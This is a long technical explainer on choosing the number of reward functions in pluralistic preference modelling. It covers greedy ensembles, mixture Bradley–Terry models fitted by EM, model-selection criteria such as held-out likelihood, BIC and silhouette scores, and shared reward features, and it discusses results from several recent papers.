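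The amount of real disagreement left in the residuals determines what a late member learns. With four votes per pair, noise contributes 0.034 to the mean squared residual in the example, however good the ensemble is. Real disagreement makes up 66% of that residual error after one member, 26% after two, and 4% after three. The fourth member is therefore fitted to residuals that are 96% noise, and a fifth would have only noise to fit.

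As an extreme case of fitting noise, suppose we add a member to a perfectly calibrated ensemble, and that member has memorized the direction of the sampling error on every training pair. Its best weight on the training data is about a third, which lowers the training error from 0.034 to 0.012. On new pairs, the member's choices are unrelated to the votes, and the same weight raises the error by 0.022, as much as it fell in training. Halpern and colleagues go through the training data only once, partly to avoid this kind of overfitting, so the increase in error should be much smaller in practice. Even so, the training error can't show when to stop adding members.

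### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues needed datasets in which several annotators had judged the same pair, which ruled out many popular ones. They used four:

| Dataset | Pairs | Prompts for training / testing | Votes per pair | Average majority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4,791 / 532 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 9,402 / 1,000 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 10,000 / 1,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
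| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 729 / 845 | 7.6 | 84% |

The votes mean somewhat different things in each dataset. In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two subject experts compared chatbot answers. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness, and the researchers turned those ratings into comparisons. Reddit TL;DR contains choices between two summaries of a post, and only a small part of the original dataset had more than one vote per pair. PersonalLLM's ten "annotators" are not people but reward models that other developers had trained, so an ensemble fitted to it imitates a known set of reward functions.

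On each dataset, the researchers built an ensemble of eight reward functions from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, a relatively small open language model from Meta. They compared the ensemble's error on held-out prompts with the lowest error any single reward function could reach if it had to give a yes-or-no answer for every pair. Ensembles of two to four members beat this limit on all four datasets. The gains tapered off at about six members.

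They also tested whether the members differed from each other. Each member ranked 100 varied responses to each of 50 new prompts, and the researchers used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how similar the rankings were. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Averaging the published values over all pairs of members gives 0.15 on MultiPref, 0.20 on HelpSteer2, 0.26 on PersonalLLM and 0.40 on Reddit TL;DR.

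The correlations between members vary widely on MultiPref. The second member correlates negatively with six of the other seven, much like the second member in the example population, which mostly opposes the first. The fifth, seventh and eighth correlate with each other at 0.60 to 0.69, so any two of them order at least 80% of response pairs the same way. At least some of the late training runs apparently produced near-repeats. Low correlations elsewhere don't prove that the members capture distinct viewpoints, since members fitted to unrelated noise would also have low correlations.

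The sample answers in Halpern and colleagues' paper suggest that the members differ mostly in style. When asked whether the Bible is based on facts, all five members shown chose cautious, neutral answers, and one of these answers was a single short sentence. When asked which sport is hardest, the first and fifth members appear to have chosen the same response. The researchers selected these prompts by hand and describe the training procedure as a proof of concept.

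### How strong the evidence is

The single-reward baseline is a low bar on some of these datasets. Consider an ensemble whose first member ranks responses arbitrarily and whose second member reverses that ranking, each with a weight of one half. Its vote fraction is 0.5 on every pair, so it contains no information about anyone's preferences. If a share $m$ of annotators chose the majority's response, this ensemble has a squared error of $(m-0.5)^2$ and the baseline has $(1-m)^2$. The baseline's error minus the ensemble's is

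$$(1-m)^2 - (m-0.5)^2 = 0.75 - m.$$

This is linear in $m$, so comparing the two across a dataset requires only the average majority share. The empty ensemble beats the baseline by 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and loses by 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. (If MultiPref's majority share were at the coin-toss level of 69%, the margin there would be 0.06.) On two of the four datasets, then, an ensemble can beat the baseline without learning which response people prefer. The results on the other two, especially Reddit TL;DR, are better evidence that the ensembles learned something.

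The baseline also has an advantage that an ensemble must overcome to beat it. It uses the majority's choice on each held-out pair, even when that majority arose by chance among three or four voters. In the example population with four votes per pair, its error would be 0.061, while that of the best real reward function, which follows group A, would be 0.099.

The bigger problem is the yes-or-no requirement. The probabilities from a single Bradley–Terry model can match the example population's vote fractions almost perfectly. Li and colleagues prove a more general result for a language model that outputs an estimate of the vote fraction. If training rewards the model according to squared error and the model is flexible enough, it maximizes its reward by reporting the true fraction on almost every pair. A single model of this kind could therefore, in theory, have zero calibration error.

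Halpern and colleagues train their first member as a probabilistic model that matches the vote fractions through $\sigma$, but they then discard the probabilities and count only which response scores higher. They could measure the error of those probabilities on the held-out prompts without extra training, but they don't report it. If the eight-member ensemble had a lower error than its first member's probabilities, that would be much more informative than beating the yes-or-no limit.

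Their choice of baseline makes sense because they want to know what the trained language models will do. A model trained hard on a single reward function won't reproduce that function's probabilities, but an ensemble can come much closer to the vote fractions. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that a small ensemble can help a developer who plans to sample members by weight.

People who all have the same tastes but waver can produce the same vote fractions as groups A, B and C. Every line of the stagewise table would then be the same, including the four members at the end, so the table isn't evidence that the population contains several groups. For the same reason, the curve flattening at six members doesn't mean that there are about six kinds of people. It can also flatten because a greedy method has trouble finding the remaining members, or because the training data are too noisy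 to fit them.

Halpern and colleagues presented this work at NeurIPS 2025. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no replication or direct extension. A related paper, *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), avoids having to discover the groups by assuming that the developer lists them in advance and can see which ones each user belongs to. The groups may overlap, so $K$ of them can combine in up to $2^K$ ways, and training a separate model for each combination would leave very little data per model. The paper's algorithm instead trains one model that takes the user's groups as input. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the share of the smallest one. Adding a tenth group therefore requires very few extra comparisons unless it is smaller than the other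 nine.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have given 8% more satisfaction than the algorithm's choices did. For a method that ignores groups, the gap was 28%. Someone still has to identify the right groups, because the method doesn't protect people whose shared tastes define a group nobody listed.

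### A stopping rule

Halpern and colleagues suggest stopping at a fixed ensemble size or when the held-out error stops improving. Under the second rule, any decrease in error counts as an improvement, even one that could easily be due to chance. A stricter rule would count a decrease only if it is large compared with its standard error.

For held-out pair $i$, compute how much the squared error falls when the ensemble grows from *k* members to *k* + 1:

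$$D_i = \big(\hat p_{k,i} - \tilde p_i\big)^2 - \big(\hat p_{k+1,i} - \tilde p_i\big)^2$$

Both ensembles face the same votes, so most of the sampling noise cancels. Next, average the $D_i$ within each prompt, because pairs that share a prompt are not independent. PersonalLLM has about 25 pairs per prompt, and treating them as independent could make the standard error much too small. If $\bar D$ is the mean of the prompt averages, $s$ their standard deviation and $G$ the number of prompts, keep the new member only if

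$$\bar D > c \cdot \frac{s}{\sqrt{G}}.$$

The constant $c$ sets how strict the rule is. With $c = 0$, it is the ordinary rule of stopping at the first increase in error. A higher value can make the rule stop before a real improvement, such as the fourth stage in the example, where the error falls from 0.00125 to zero. MultiPref's 532 test prompts contain about 940 pairs if they are typical of the dataset. With that many independent pairs and four votes on each, the measured improvement at that stage would average 2.3 standard errors.

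| Required improvement | Chance of keeping a useless member | Chance of keeping the fourth member |
|---|---|---|
| Any decrease | 50% | 99% |
| 1 standard error | 16% | 90% |
| 2 standard errors | 2% | 61% |

The middle column assumes that the useless member leaves the true error unchanged, so its measured effect is equally likely to be positive or negative. A member that does serious harm is easier to reject, but one with a weight of 0.01 does so little harm that the test is little better than chance.

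A developer could also train all eight members and pick the lowest point on the curve, but this is worse than stopping at the first increase. If the last four members are useless and their measured effects are independent, the lowest point falls at the correct size only 27% of the time. Otherwise the chosen ensemble is too large, because any of the four larger sizes can score slightly lower by chance.

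Early additions are much easier to judge. In the example, the improvement from adding the second member reaches two standard errors with about 20 held-out pairs, the third with about 60, and the fourth with about 720. A threshold of two standard errors is therefore unlikely to stop the procedure too early unless the held-out set is tiny or the remaining improvement is small.

How strict the test should be depends on how the developer will use the ensemble. Under the max-min objective, a single spurious member can prevent the model from improving at all, so two standard errors is a sensible minimum. When the system samples members by weight, leaving out the fourth member raises calibration error by only 0.00125, so either one or two standard errors will do. When users choose their own member, passing the test matters less than having a member close to each group above the chosen minimum size,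 which this error curve doesn't measure.

After one failed test, it may still be worth training another member, because a greedy method can add a good member right after a poor one. Comparing *k* members with *k* + 2 reduces the risk of stopping too early, but requires another training run. The held-out pairs used to choose the ensemble's size will make it look slightly better than it is, so the final error estimate should come from a third set of prompts.

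The standard error covers only the choice of prompts and votes, not the randomness of training, so a member that barely passes may have done so because of a lucky run. Retraining that member two or three times with different random seeds takes little compute compared with training and running another language model for it.

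## Fitting mixtures of several sizes and comparing them

The greedy procedure uses only vote fractions and ignores who cast each vote. If the dataset has annotator identifiers, a developer can instead fit a mixture model, which learns all *K* reward functions at once and infers which annotators belong with each. The developer chooses *K* before fitting, so finding a good value requires fitting mixtures of several sizes and comparing them.

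### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

In this model, each annotator belongs to one of *K* hidden groups, and group $k$ has a share $\pi_k$ of the population. Everyone in the group votes according to the same Bradley–Terry reward function $r_k$. If annotator $i$ preferred $y_m^+$ to $y_m^-$ in comparison $m$, the probability of all that annotator's votes under group $k$ is

$$L_{ik} = \prod_{m} \sigma\big(r_k(x_m,y_m^+) - r_k(x_m,y_m^-)\big).$$

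Nobody observes the groups, so the log-likelihood of the dataset averages over them:

$$\ell = \sum_i \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k L_{ik}.$$

The sum over groups is outside the product over votes because each person belongs to the same group for every vote. This is how the model uses the identifiers. If each vote could come from a different group, the model would predict only a vote fraction for each pair, and anonymous data would be just as useful.

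### Expectation-maximization, step by step

Expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between assigning people to groups and training one ordinary reward function on each group's votes. Either problem would be easy if the developer knew the answer to the other.

1. Start with *K* different reward functions and a guess at the weights $\pi_k$.
2. In the E-step, compute the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, given their votes:
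$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k L_{ik}}{\sum_{j} \pi_j L_{ij}}.$$
3. In the M-step, set $\pi_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all annotators, and train $r_k$ on everyone's votes, with each vote of annotator $i$ weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\ell$ stops rising.

No round can lower $\ell$, provided that the M-step improves its weighted objective or at least leaves it no worse.

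Suppose members of the example population follow their group's ordering 80% of the time, and the fit has already found the right functions and weights. An annotator who made 20 comparisons has about ten votes on pair types where A and C disagree. With the odds from the section on preference data (1 to 6 at the start, and a factor of 4 for each informative vote), and leaving group B aside, the E-step gives:

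| Votes matching C's ordering, out of ten | Probability of group C |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.98 |

Under this soft assignment, the votes of someone with six matches count 73% towards C's reward function and 27% towards A's. Hard assignment puts the whole person in the most probable group. Chakraborty and colleagues use hard assignment, and their E-step also leaves out the weights $\pi_k$, so it compares only how well each function explains the person's votes. The two functions then tie for an annotator with five matches. The example has about 16 such people in A and 3 in C, so the weights would help decide where to put them.

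Hard assignment works well when people have cast many informative votes. If each person made only eight comparisons, four of them informative, C's cluster would have about 98 people, but 16 of them would actually belong to A. Their votes happened to look like C's, and grouping them with C makes the groups seem more distinct than they are. Soft assignment would count the same people only partly towards C.

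*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) writes the hard version as a single objective that scores each person's votes under whichever of the *K* functions explains them best. As with the greedy procedure, the training score can't be used to choose *K*, because the best achievable score never falls as *K* rises and is highest when every annotator has their own function.

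Shen and colleagues fit their mixture by gradient descent instead of alternating between E-steps and M-steps. The two methods are similar, because the gradient of the log-likelihood weights each component's contribution by that component's probability given the vote, which is also what the E-step computes. A more important difference is that their mixture weights depend on the prompt and their method assigns individual votes, not people, to components. The components are therefore closer to criteria, such as humor or accuracy, than to groups of annotators.

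### Repeated starts and collapsing components

EM improves whatever solution it starts near. If all *K* functions start identical, each annotator fits all of them equally well, so they stay identical. After a poor random start, two functions might split group A while a third covers both B and C, and no small change would improve the fit.

The usual remedy is to run EM from many starts and keep the fit with the highest likelihood on the training data. If a fifth of starts lead to the best solution, 14 starts give a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Larger mixtures usually have more bad solutions and need more starts, so using the same number for every size favors small mixtures. A mixture of four can always match a mixture of three by giving the fourth component no weight. If its training likelihood is lower, the optimization has failed and the comparison provides no evidence about the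 population.

Reward functions can also collapse during fitting. Under hard assignment, a function that is assigned nobody in one round has no votes to train on in the next, so it can't improve and regain people. A function assigned only two or three people can fit their votes almost perfectly, including the mistakes, and then predicts everyone else's votes poorly.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, address this with PREC, which assigns each user to one cluster but trains each cluster's reward function on everyone, giving users outside the cluster a small weight $\nu$. They call this leaky EM and set $\nu$ to 0.05. Even an empty cluster's reward function therefore trains on the whole population. They prove that each round improves a lower bound on the log-likelihood if the cluster weights stay fixed. This doesn't guarantee that the method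 finds the best clusters.

In Kim and colleagues' tests on four simulated robots, the leak improved every welfare measure they report. The largest gain was on a two-legged walker, where the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of users rose from 0.36 to 0.48. On other robots the gains were often only 0.01 to 0.03.

However, the leak also puts a minimum on the size of a group that can keep its own preferences. Suppose a group with share $w$ disagrees with everyone else about a pair, and both sides are equally consistent. Its members contribute a total weight of $w$ to their cluster's reward function and everyone else contributes $\nu(1-w)$. The group's own preference wins only if $w > \nu(1-w)$, or

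$$w > \frac{\nu}{1+\nu}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, the minimum is 4.8%. Among Kim and colleagues' 30 users, that affects only clusters of one person. In the example population, C's 100 people are above the minimum, although outsiders account for 31% of the weight in their cluster. A group of 20 would have its own cluster but would still lose every disagreement in which no other group agreed with it. A developer who wants to represent groups of 1% has to set $\nu$ below about 0.01.

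Shen and colleagues prevent collapse differently, by adding a penalty to the loss when the weights are unequal. At the strength they use, weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 add 0.10 more per vote to the loss than equal weights do. In the example, when people follow their group 80% of the time, knowing every annotator's group lowers the loss by 0.11 per vote, so the penalty is nearly as large as the entire benefit of knowing the groups. The penalty keeps all the components in use, but it makes the fitted weights poor estimates of group sizes.

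### How four methods set *K*

None of these methods estimates *K* from the votes, and their experiments contain fairly little evidence about other sizes.

Chakraborty and colleagues used two reward functions because they had built each dataset from two groups of simulated users. They trained on 60 users, 30 from each group, and after four rounds of EM every user was in the right cluster. They then used the fitted functions to assign 20 new users to clusters. The result shows that EM can find two very different groups when it is given the correct number of groups. They don't report what happens with three functions.

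Park and colleagues used data from real people, the five workers with the most comparisons in the Reddit summary dataset. They used 5,373 comparisons from each worker for training and 1,238 for validation. They compared one shared reward function, two clusters and a separate function for each worker, in effect testing sizes of 1, 2 and 5. On Llama-3-8B, both the clusters and the separate functions were significantly more accurate than the shared one when training could also adjust part of the language model. Personalization helped less when training could adjust only a final layer. With five people, though, a "cluster" is only two or three workers, and each of them had cast over 250 times as many votes as the median PRISM user.

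Their theory describes a trade-off in *K*. The bound on the total loss of reward has a variance term that grows with the number of clusters,

$$\frac{dK\log(N_p/d)}{N_p},$$

where $d$ is the number of shared features and $N_p$ the number of comparisons per person. A bias term measures how far each person's votes are from those of their cluster, and it shrinks as clusters become smaller and more alike. The best *K* balances the two, but the bound can't locate it. With 20 comparisons per person, five features and three clusters, the variance term is already 1.04 before multiplication by unknown constants. It also doesn't shrink when more people join, because the proof allows for every possible way of assigning people to clusters.

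Shen and colleagues used five components on HelpSteer2, which has five rating criteria, and ten on RPR, which has nine. They also varied the number of components, *K*. On RPR, one or five components did worse than ten, and accuracy stayed about the same above a certain size. They conclude that overestimating *K* is relatively harmless because redundant components tend to receive low weights.

Like the earlier comparison, this conclusion rests partly on choosing the best component for each criterion after the fact, and with more components, one is more likely to do well by luck. RPR has only 53 test pairs for clarity. On those pairs, the best of five components guessing independently at random would average 58% accuracy, and the best of ten would average 61%. The real components reached over 90% on several criteria, so luck doesn't explain the results, but it does make the best accuracy less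 likely to fall as *K* rises.

The fitted components also suggest that fewer would have been enough. On HelpSteer2, three of the five have nearly the same accuracy on every criterion, and the other two closely resemble each other. On RPR, three of the ten score above 90% on clarity, scientific rigor and factual accuracy and below 40% on humor. Components with similar accuracies might still disagree about individual pairs, but Shen and colleagues recognize that components can be redundant and suggest merging those whose predictions are highly correlated on held-out data.

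After fitting the mixture, Shen and colleagues train a router, a small network that reads a description of what the user wants and sets the component weights. They found that larger mixtures needed more labelled examples to train the router. On RPR, the best component for each criterion averages 92% accuracy, but the router achieves only 82% with 50 labelled examples per criterion. A developer who can't collect enough examples may be better off with a smaller mixture, even if its best components are slightly worse.

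The same experiments show that a single fit can be unreliable. When Shen and colleagues built a mixture with fixed weights on a 3-billion-parameter model, it averaged 78% on RPR, compared with 66% for the single function. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the mixture averaged 61% and the single function 62%. Someone who tested only the larger model might have concluded that the data contained nothing for a mixture to capture.

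Kim and colleagues leave the choice of *K* to whoever deploys the robots. They argue that every extra reward function produces another control policy to validate. In the United States, for example, a medical exoskeleton needs software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. The researchers tested *K* = 2, 3 and 5 on 30 scripted users, who labelled short recordings of robot movement as good or bad. For comparison, they also trained one policy for everyone (*K* = 1) and a separate policy for each user (*K* = 30).

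With accurate labels, three and five clusters beat all the alternatives on every robot in average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30%, and a measure that penalizes inequality. Two clusters did nearly as well. The pattern mostly persisted when the researchers corrupted 16% or 28% of the labels. Separate policies for each user did worse because each user had supplied only 50 or 100 labels. Of the four methods, this one gives the best evidence that an intermediate size can beat both extremes, although scripted users with three simple tastes are much easier to group than real people.

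### Held-out likelihood

Held-out likelihood is the safest general criterion for comparing mixtures of neural reward functions. The developer fits a mixture of each size on part of the data and computes the log-likelihood of the rest. This method doesn't require a parameter count or a measure of distance between people, but the size it favors depends on which data the developer holds out.

If the held-out votes are chosen at random, the model has seen other votes by the same person, so it can use that person's group probabilities $\gamma_{ik}$ to make predictions. It may also have seen other people's votes on the same pair. An extra component can then improve the score by memorizing which response won on particular pairs, without learning anything that applies to new prompts.

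**Holding out whole prompts** removes the second problem. The test then measures whether each reward function works on new prompts for annotators the model has already assigned to groups. Park and colleagues also took their validation votes from the five workers in their training data, which suits a system that will serve only those five.

Holding out **whole annotators** tests whether the groups exist outside the training sample. The model has no earlier votes from these people, so it must start from the weights $\pi_k$. An accidental split of group A would help little on this test, because new members of A wouldn't share the chance pattern that created the split. Holding out people and prompts together is the most demanding version and the right one for a public chatbot.

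When annotators are new, the developer should score each person's votes together, using the formula for $\ell$, because scoring them separately ignores that they come from the same person. In the example population with 80% consistency, one flexible reward function has an average loss of 0.606 per vote. The correct three-component mixture has the same loss if the developer scores each vote separately, but at most 0.545 per vote if the developer scores all 20 of a person's votes together. A developer who scored votes separately would see no benefit from a second or third component and would stop at one.

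If the finished system will choose an ensemble member from a user's first few votes, the test can imitate that. The developer computes each held-out annotator's group probabilities from, say, five of their votes, then scores the predictions for the remaining votes. A component that represents a real group but is hard to recognize from five votes would do little to improve the score or to help users.

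Small groups make this kind of test noisy. If the developer holds out 100 of the 1,000 annotators, a group of 2% has two people in the test on average, and a 13% chance of having none. Cross-validation helps because it tests everyone once. The developer splits the annotators into ten sets and holds out each in turn. This takes ten times as many fits, on top of the repeated starts. The stopping rule from the last section still applies to the resulting differences, but the independent units are now annotators instead of prompts.

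### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids holding out data by charging a fee for every parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\,\hat\ell + p\log n.$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is the highest log-likelihood on the training data, $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the sample size. The developer fits a mixture of each size and picks the one with the lowest BIC.

Suppose each reward function in the example is a weighted sum of 20 features. An extra component adds 21 parameters, one for each feature and one for its weight in the mixture. The component has to raise twice the log-likelihood by $21 \times \log 20{,}000 = 208$ if the sample is the 20,000 votes, but only by $21 \times \log 1{,}000 = 145$ if it is the 1,000 annotators.

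Neither choice is clearly right. The formula assumes independent observations, and an annotator's votes are linked through their group. A component's weight depends on how many annotators belong to it, which favors counting annotators, but the estimate of its reward function depends on how many votes they cast, which favors counting votes. For C's component, using 2,000 votes for the 20 features and 1,000 annotators for the weight gives a penalty of about 159.

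The choice of penalty matters little in this example. Suppose 1,000 people each make 20 comparisons and follow their own ordering 80% of the time, and a small group disagrees with everyone else on half of the pairs. On average, the group needs about 27 members (2.7%) to justify its own component under the larger penalty and about 20 (2%) under the smaller one. Both are far below the 10% minimum from earlier.

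The number of parameters is a much bigger problem. A linear head on Llama-3-8B has 4,096 features, so an extra component has 4,097 parameters and a penalty of at least 28,301. A model that gives each of the 20,000 votes a probability of one half has a log-likelihood of −13,863, and a perfect model has a log-likelihood of zero. Twice the difference is 27,726, which is less than the penalty, so BIC would select a single reward function whatever the votes were.

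Counting every parameter is wrong here because regularization and early stopping keep the weights from varying freely in most of those 4,096 directions. There is no agreed way to count the remaining directions. Fine-tuning the whole network raises the nominal count to 8 billion, although the ensemble may behave much the same.

BIC also relies on a derivation that fails for mixtures. It approximates the probability of the data, averaged over all parameter values, by assuming that the likelihood has a single rounded peak that narrows in every direction as data accumulate. Under that assumption, each parameter adds $\log n$ to the penalty. A mixture with a surplus component has no such peak, because some parameters can change without affecting the likelihood, whether the component is empty or a copy of another. Those parameters should add less than $\log n$.

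Rousseau and Mengersen's calculation, in the section on the upper limit, shows how large the discrepancy can be. With a uniform prior on the weights, the total penalty for an unneeded component is about $\log n$, because the prior only has to put that component's weight close to zero. For 1,000 annotators, this penalty is 6.9, compared with 145 under BIC. BIC is therefore too strict about extra components, which does no harm when a component is useless but can lead to rejecting a small group that is real.

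BIC is a reasonable quick screen for mixture sizes when the reward functions are small and linear, with a fixed set of features. For reward functions fine-tuned from a language model, held-out likelihood is better.

### The silhouette score

The silhouette score ignores votes once the clusters exist, and asks only whether the clusters are compact and well separated. For person $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other people in the same cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to people in the nearest other cluster. The person's score is

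$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)},$$

and the developer picks the *K* with the highest average. A score near 1 means that people are much closer to their own cluster than to any other. A negative score means they are in the wrong one.

In the example population, a natural distance between two people is the share of pairs on which they disagree. It is zero within a group and 0.5 between any two groups. Three clusters score 1, and the best two clusters, which combine B and C, score 0.85. If people follow their ordering only 80% of the time, two members of the same group disagree on 32% of pairs, and the scores fall to 0.36 for three clusters and 0.31 for two. The correct number of clusters still scores higher, but only by a small margin, because C's members account for only a tenth of the average.

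This is harder with real data. If annotators each judge 20 of 5,000 pairs at random, two of them share only 0.08 pairs on average, so the developer can't compute the distances directly and has to fit a reward function to each person first. With 20 votes per person, those functions are very noisy.

The score is also undefined for a single cluster, so a developer can't use it to show that one reward function is enough. And it may be highest at a number of clusters that has no practical use. In a 2026 study of crowds of language models, it peaked at two clusters, which was too coarse for the clusters' purpose.

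Kim and colleagues' results show a similar conflict. They computed silhouette scores to compare clustering methods, not to choose *K*, and used the true preferences of their scripted users, which no developer would have. The average over the four robots was highest at two clusters:

| | *K* = 2 | *K* = 3 | *K* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC's clusters | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Random clusters | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
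| Difference | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Yet three and five clusters consistently beat every alternative on user satisfaction. One possible reason is that the score of random clusters, shown in the second row, also falls as *K* rises, which puts larger sizes at a disadvantage unrelated to the population. Measured against random clusters, five is the best of the three sizes.

A related measure, the Calinski–Harabasz index, compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. It averaged 406, 411 and 383, with the highest average for three clusters. On individual robots, the number of clusters with the highest index ranged from two to five. Both measures describe the shape of the clusters, but neither measures how much people would benefit from adding another member to the ensemble.

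### A Dirichlet-process prior and the effective number of members

A developer can also avoid fixing *K* and let a Bayesian model decide how many components to use. The common choice of prior is a Dirichlet process, which allows an unlimited number of groups but expects most people to belong to a few large ones. It's easiest to describe as a rule for assigning annotators one at a time. If $n$ people already have groups and $n_k$ of them are in group $k$, the next person joins

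$$\text{group } k \text{ with probability } \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}, \qquad \text{a new group with probability } \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}.$$

Annotators are therefore more likely to join large groups, and new groups become rarer as the dataset grows. The fit combines these probabilities with the votes, so an annotator whose votes match no existing group well is more likely to start a new one.

The developer no longer picks *K* but has to pick $\alpha$, which has a similar effect. Before seeing any votes, the prior expects the following number of groups among 1,000 annotators:

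| $\alpha$ | Expected number of groups |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 27 |

With many votes per person, the data can override these expectations for large groups. A group of ten people with 20 votes each has much less influence, so the developer should check whether it still appears when $\alpha$ changes. As described earlier, the number of components can also grow with the dataset if the reward functions are even slightly wrong.

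A study from September 2026 tested a mixture Bradley–Terry model with this kind of prior on artificial votes with known components. The method recovered the components reliably when there were up to four, and did worse with five. Four isn't a general limit, because recovery depends on how many votes each person casts and how much the groups disagree. A developer can check their own fitted mixture in a similar way, by using it to generate artificial votes with the same number of annotators and comparisons as the real dataset, then fitting the model again. If the second fit doesn't recover the groups that produced the votes, the first fit can't be trusted to have found real ones either.

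The same study applied the model to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. It reported an effective number of components of 2.57. The effective number of members is the exponential of the entropy of the weights:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j \alpha_j \log \alpha_j\Big).$$

Here the $\alpha_j$ are the weights of the components, not the parameter of the prior. Three equal weights give exactly 3, three unequal weights give less, and a component with almost no weight adds almost nothing. The measure is therefore convenient for a Dirichlet-process fit, which often contains several tiny components that appear and disappear during the computation.

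For the same reason, the effective number understates small groups. The example population has three groups, but their weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an effective number of 2.45. Rounding that to 2 would leave out group C. Without C, the effective number would be 1.89, so C adds only 0.56 despite being a tenth of the population. A further group of 1% would add about 0.1.

Different populations can also have nearly the same effective number. Weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 2.57, the value for the Moral Machine data. One group of 76% and five of 4.8% each give 2.55. A developer who requires a member for every group of at least 10% would need three members in the first case and one in the second, so they have to use the individual weights to decide.

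## Choosing the number of shared reward functions that each person's reward combines

A mixture model assigns each person to a group, but people may combine the same few tastes in different proportions. One person cares mainly about brevity and a little about warmth, another cares equally about both, and a third wants long, warm answers. For such a population, a few shared reward functions can replace a much larger ensemble that has one reward function per group.

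### Two tastes and many mixtures

Suppose $\phi_1$ scores a response's brevity, $\phi_2$ scores its warmth, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of the two. The two weights are the coordinates of a point in a plane. The point's direction from the origin alone determines which response the person prefers, while its distance affects how consistently they vote. If the directions of the score differences between responses are spread evenly around the circle, two people whose directions differ by 18 degrees disagree on 18/180, or 10%, of pairs.

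The best group ensemble places its *k* members at equal intervals around the circle. The person furthest from any member is then 180/*k* degrees from the nearest one, and disagrees with it on 1/*k* of pairs. If nobody is to disagree with their nearest member on more than 10% of pairs, the ensemble needs 10 members, whereas two shared functions represent everyone exactly. The difference grows quickly with the number of tastes:

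| Independent tastes | Shared functions needed | Group members needed for at most 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | at least 41 |
| 6 | 6 | at least 2,000 |

The last two figures come from dividing the surface of a sphere by the part of it within 18 degrees of one member.

The saving matters if the system serves individuals, but not if it only has to reproduce vote fractions. People in the two-taste population split evenly on every pair. An ensemble of two equally weighted members with opposite tastes therefore has zero calibration error, even though the average person disagrees with the closer member on a quarter of pairs.

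The example population needs three shared functions, as many as it has groups, so sharing doesn't reduce the number there either. All three groups agree on type 4, so with only two functions their directions would all lie in one half of the circle, with one group's direction between the other two. That group could never be alone in its preference, but A is alone on type 1, B on type 2 and C on type 3.

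Methods that don't allow negative weights need *k* + 1 functions to cover every combination of *k* independent tastes, so the numbers reported for different methods aren't directly comparable.

### The cost of another weight

Once the developer has learned the shared functions, an ordinary logistic regression on a new user's comparisons estimates that user's weights. With *n* comparisons and *k* weights, the mean squared error of the estimated score gaps is about $4k/n$ when gaps are small, using the approximation from the section on the upper limit. Each extra function adds about $4/n$ to this error, so it helps only if it contributes more than that to the variance of the user's score gaps.

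Suppose four uncorrelated functions contribute 1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.03. The total error is then:

| Functions used | 10 comparisons | 20 comparisons | 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The best number is one after 10 comparisons, two after 20 and three after 100, although the population hasn't changed.

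Surplus functions do much less harm if the developer pulls each weight towards the population average, which statisticians call shrinkage. A function that contributes $v$ then adds an error of $vs/(v+s)$, where $s = 4/n$, which is always less than the error of $v$ from omitting it. In the example, all four functions together have an error of 0.57 after 10 comparisons, lower than any value in that column. This is an ideal case, because the developer would have to know how much each weight varies between people. Still, the right number of functions depends on the fitting method as well as the population.

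Learning the shared functions takes data from many people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) warns that with too many functions, the model may in effect become a separate reward function for each rater. The paper also proves a bound on the difference between the training loss and the loss for the whole population. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters lowers the bound only to a fixed level, and lowering it further takes more raters. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each sampled rater makes only one. This isn't a practical way to collect the data, because one comparison per person can't show which preferences tend to occur together in the same person.

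### Cross-validation in PAL and LoRe

In *PAL* (2024), the number to choose is the number of prototypes, which are learned points in the same space as the responses. Each user has an ideal point, a weighted average of the prototypes, and a response gets a higher reward the closer it is to that point. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes an implementation that replaces the distance with a dot product. If the ideal point enters that product directly, the user's reward is exactly a weighted sum of one reward function per prototype. PAL's original algorithm first passes the ideal point through a neural network, so its reward is only approximately such a sum.

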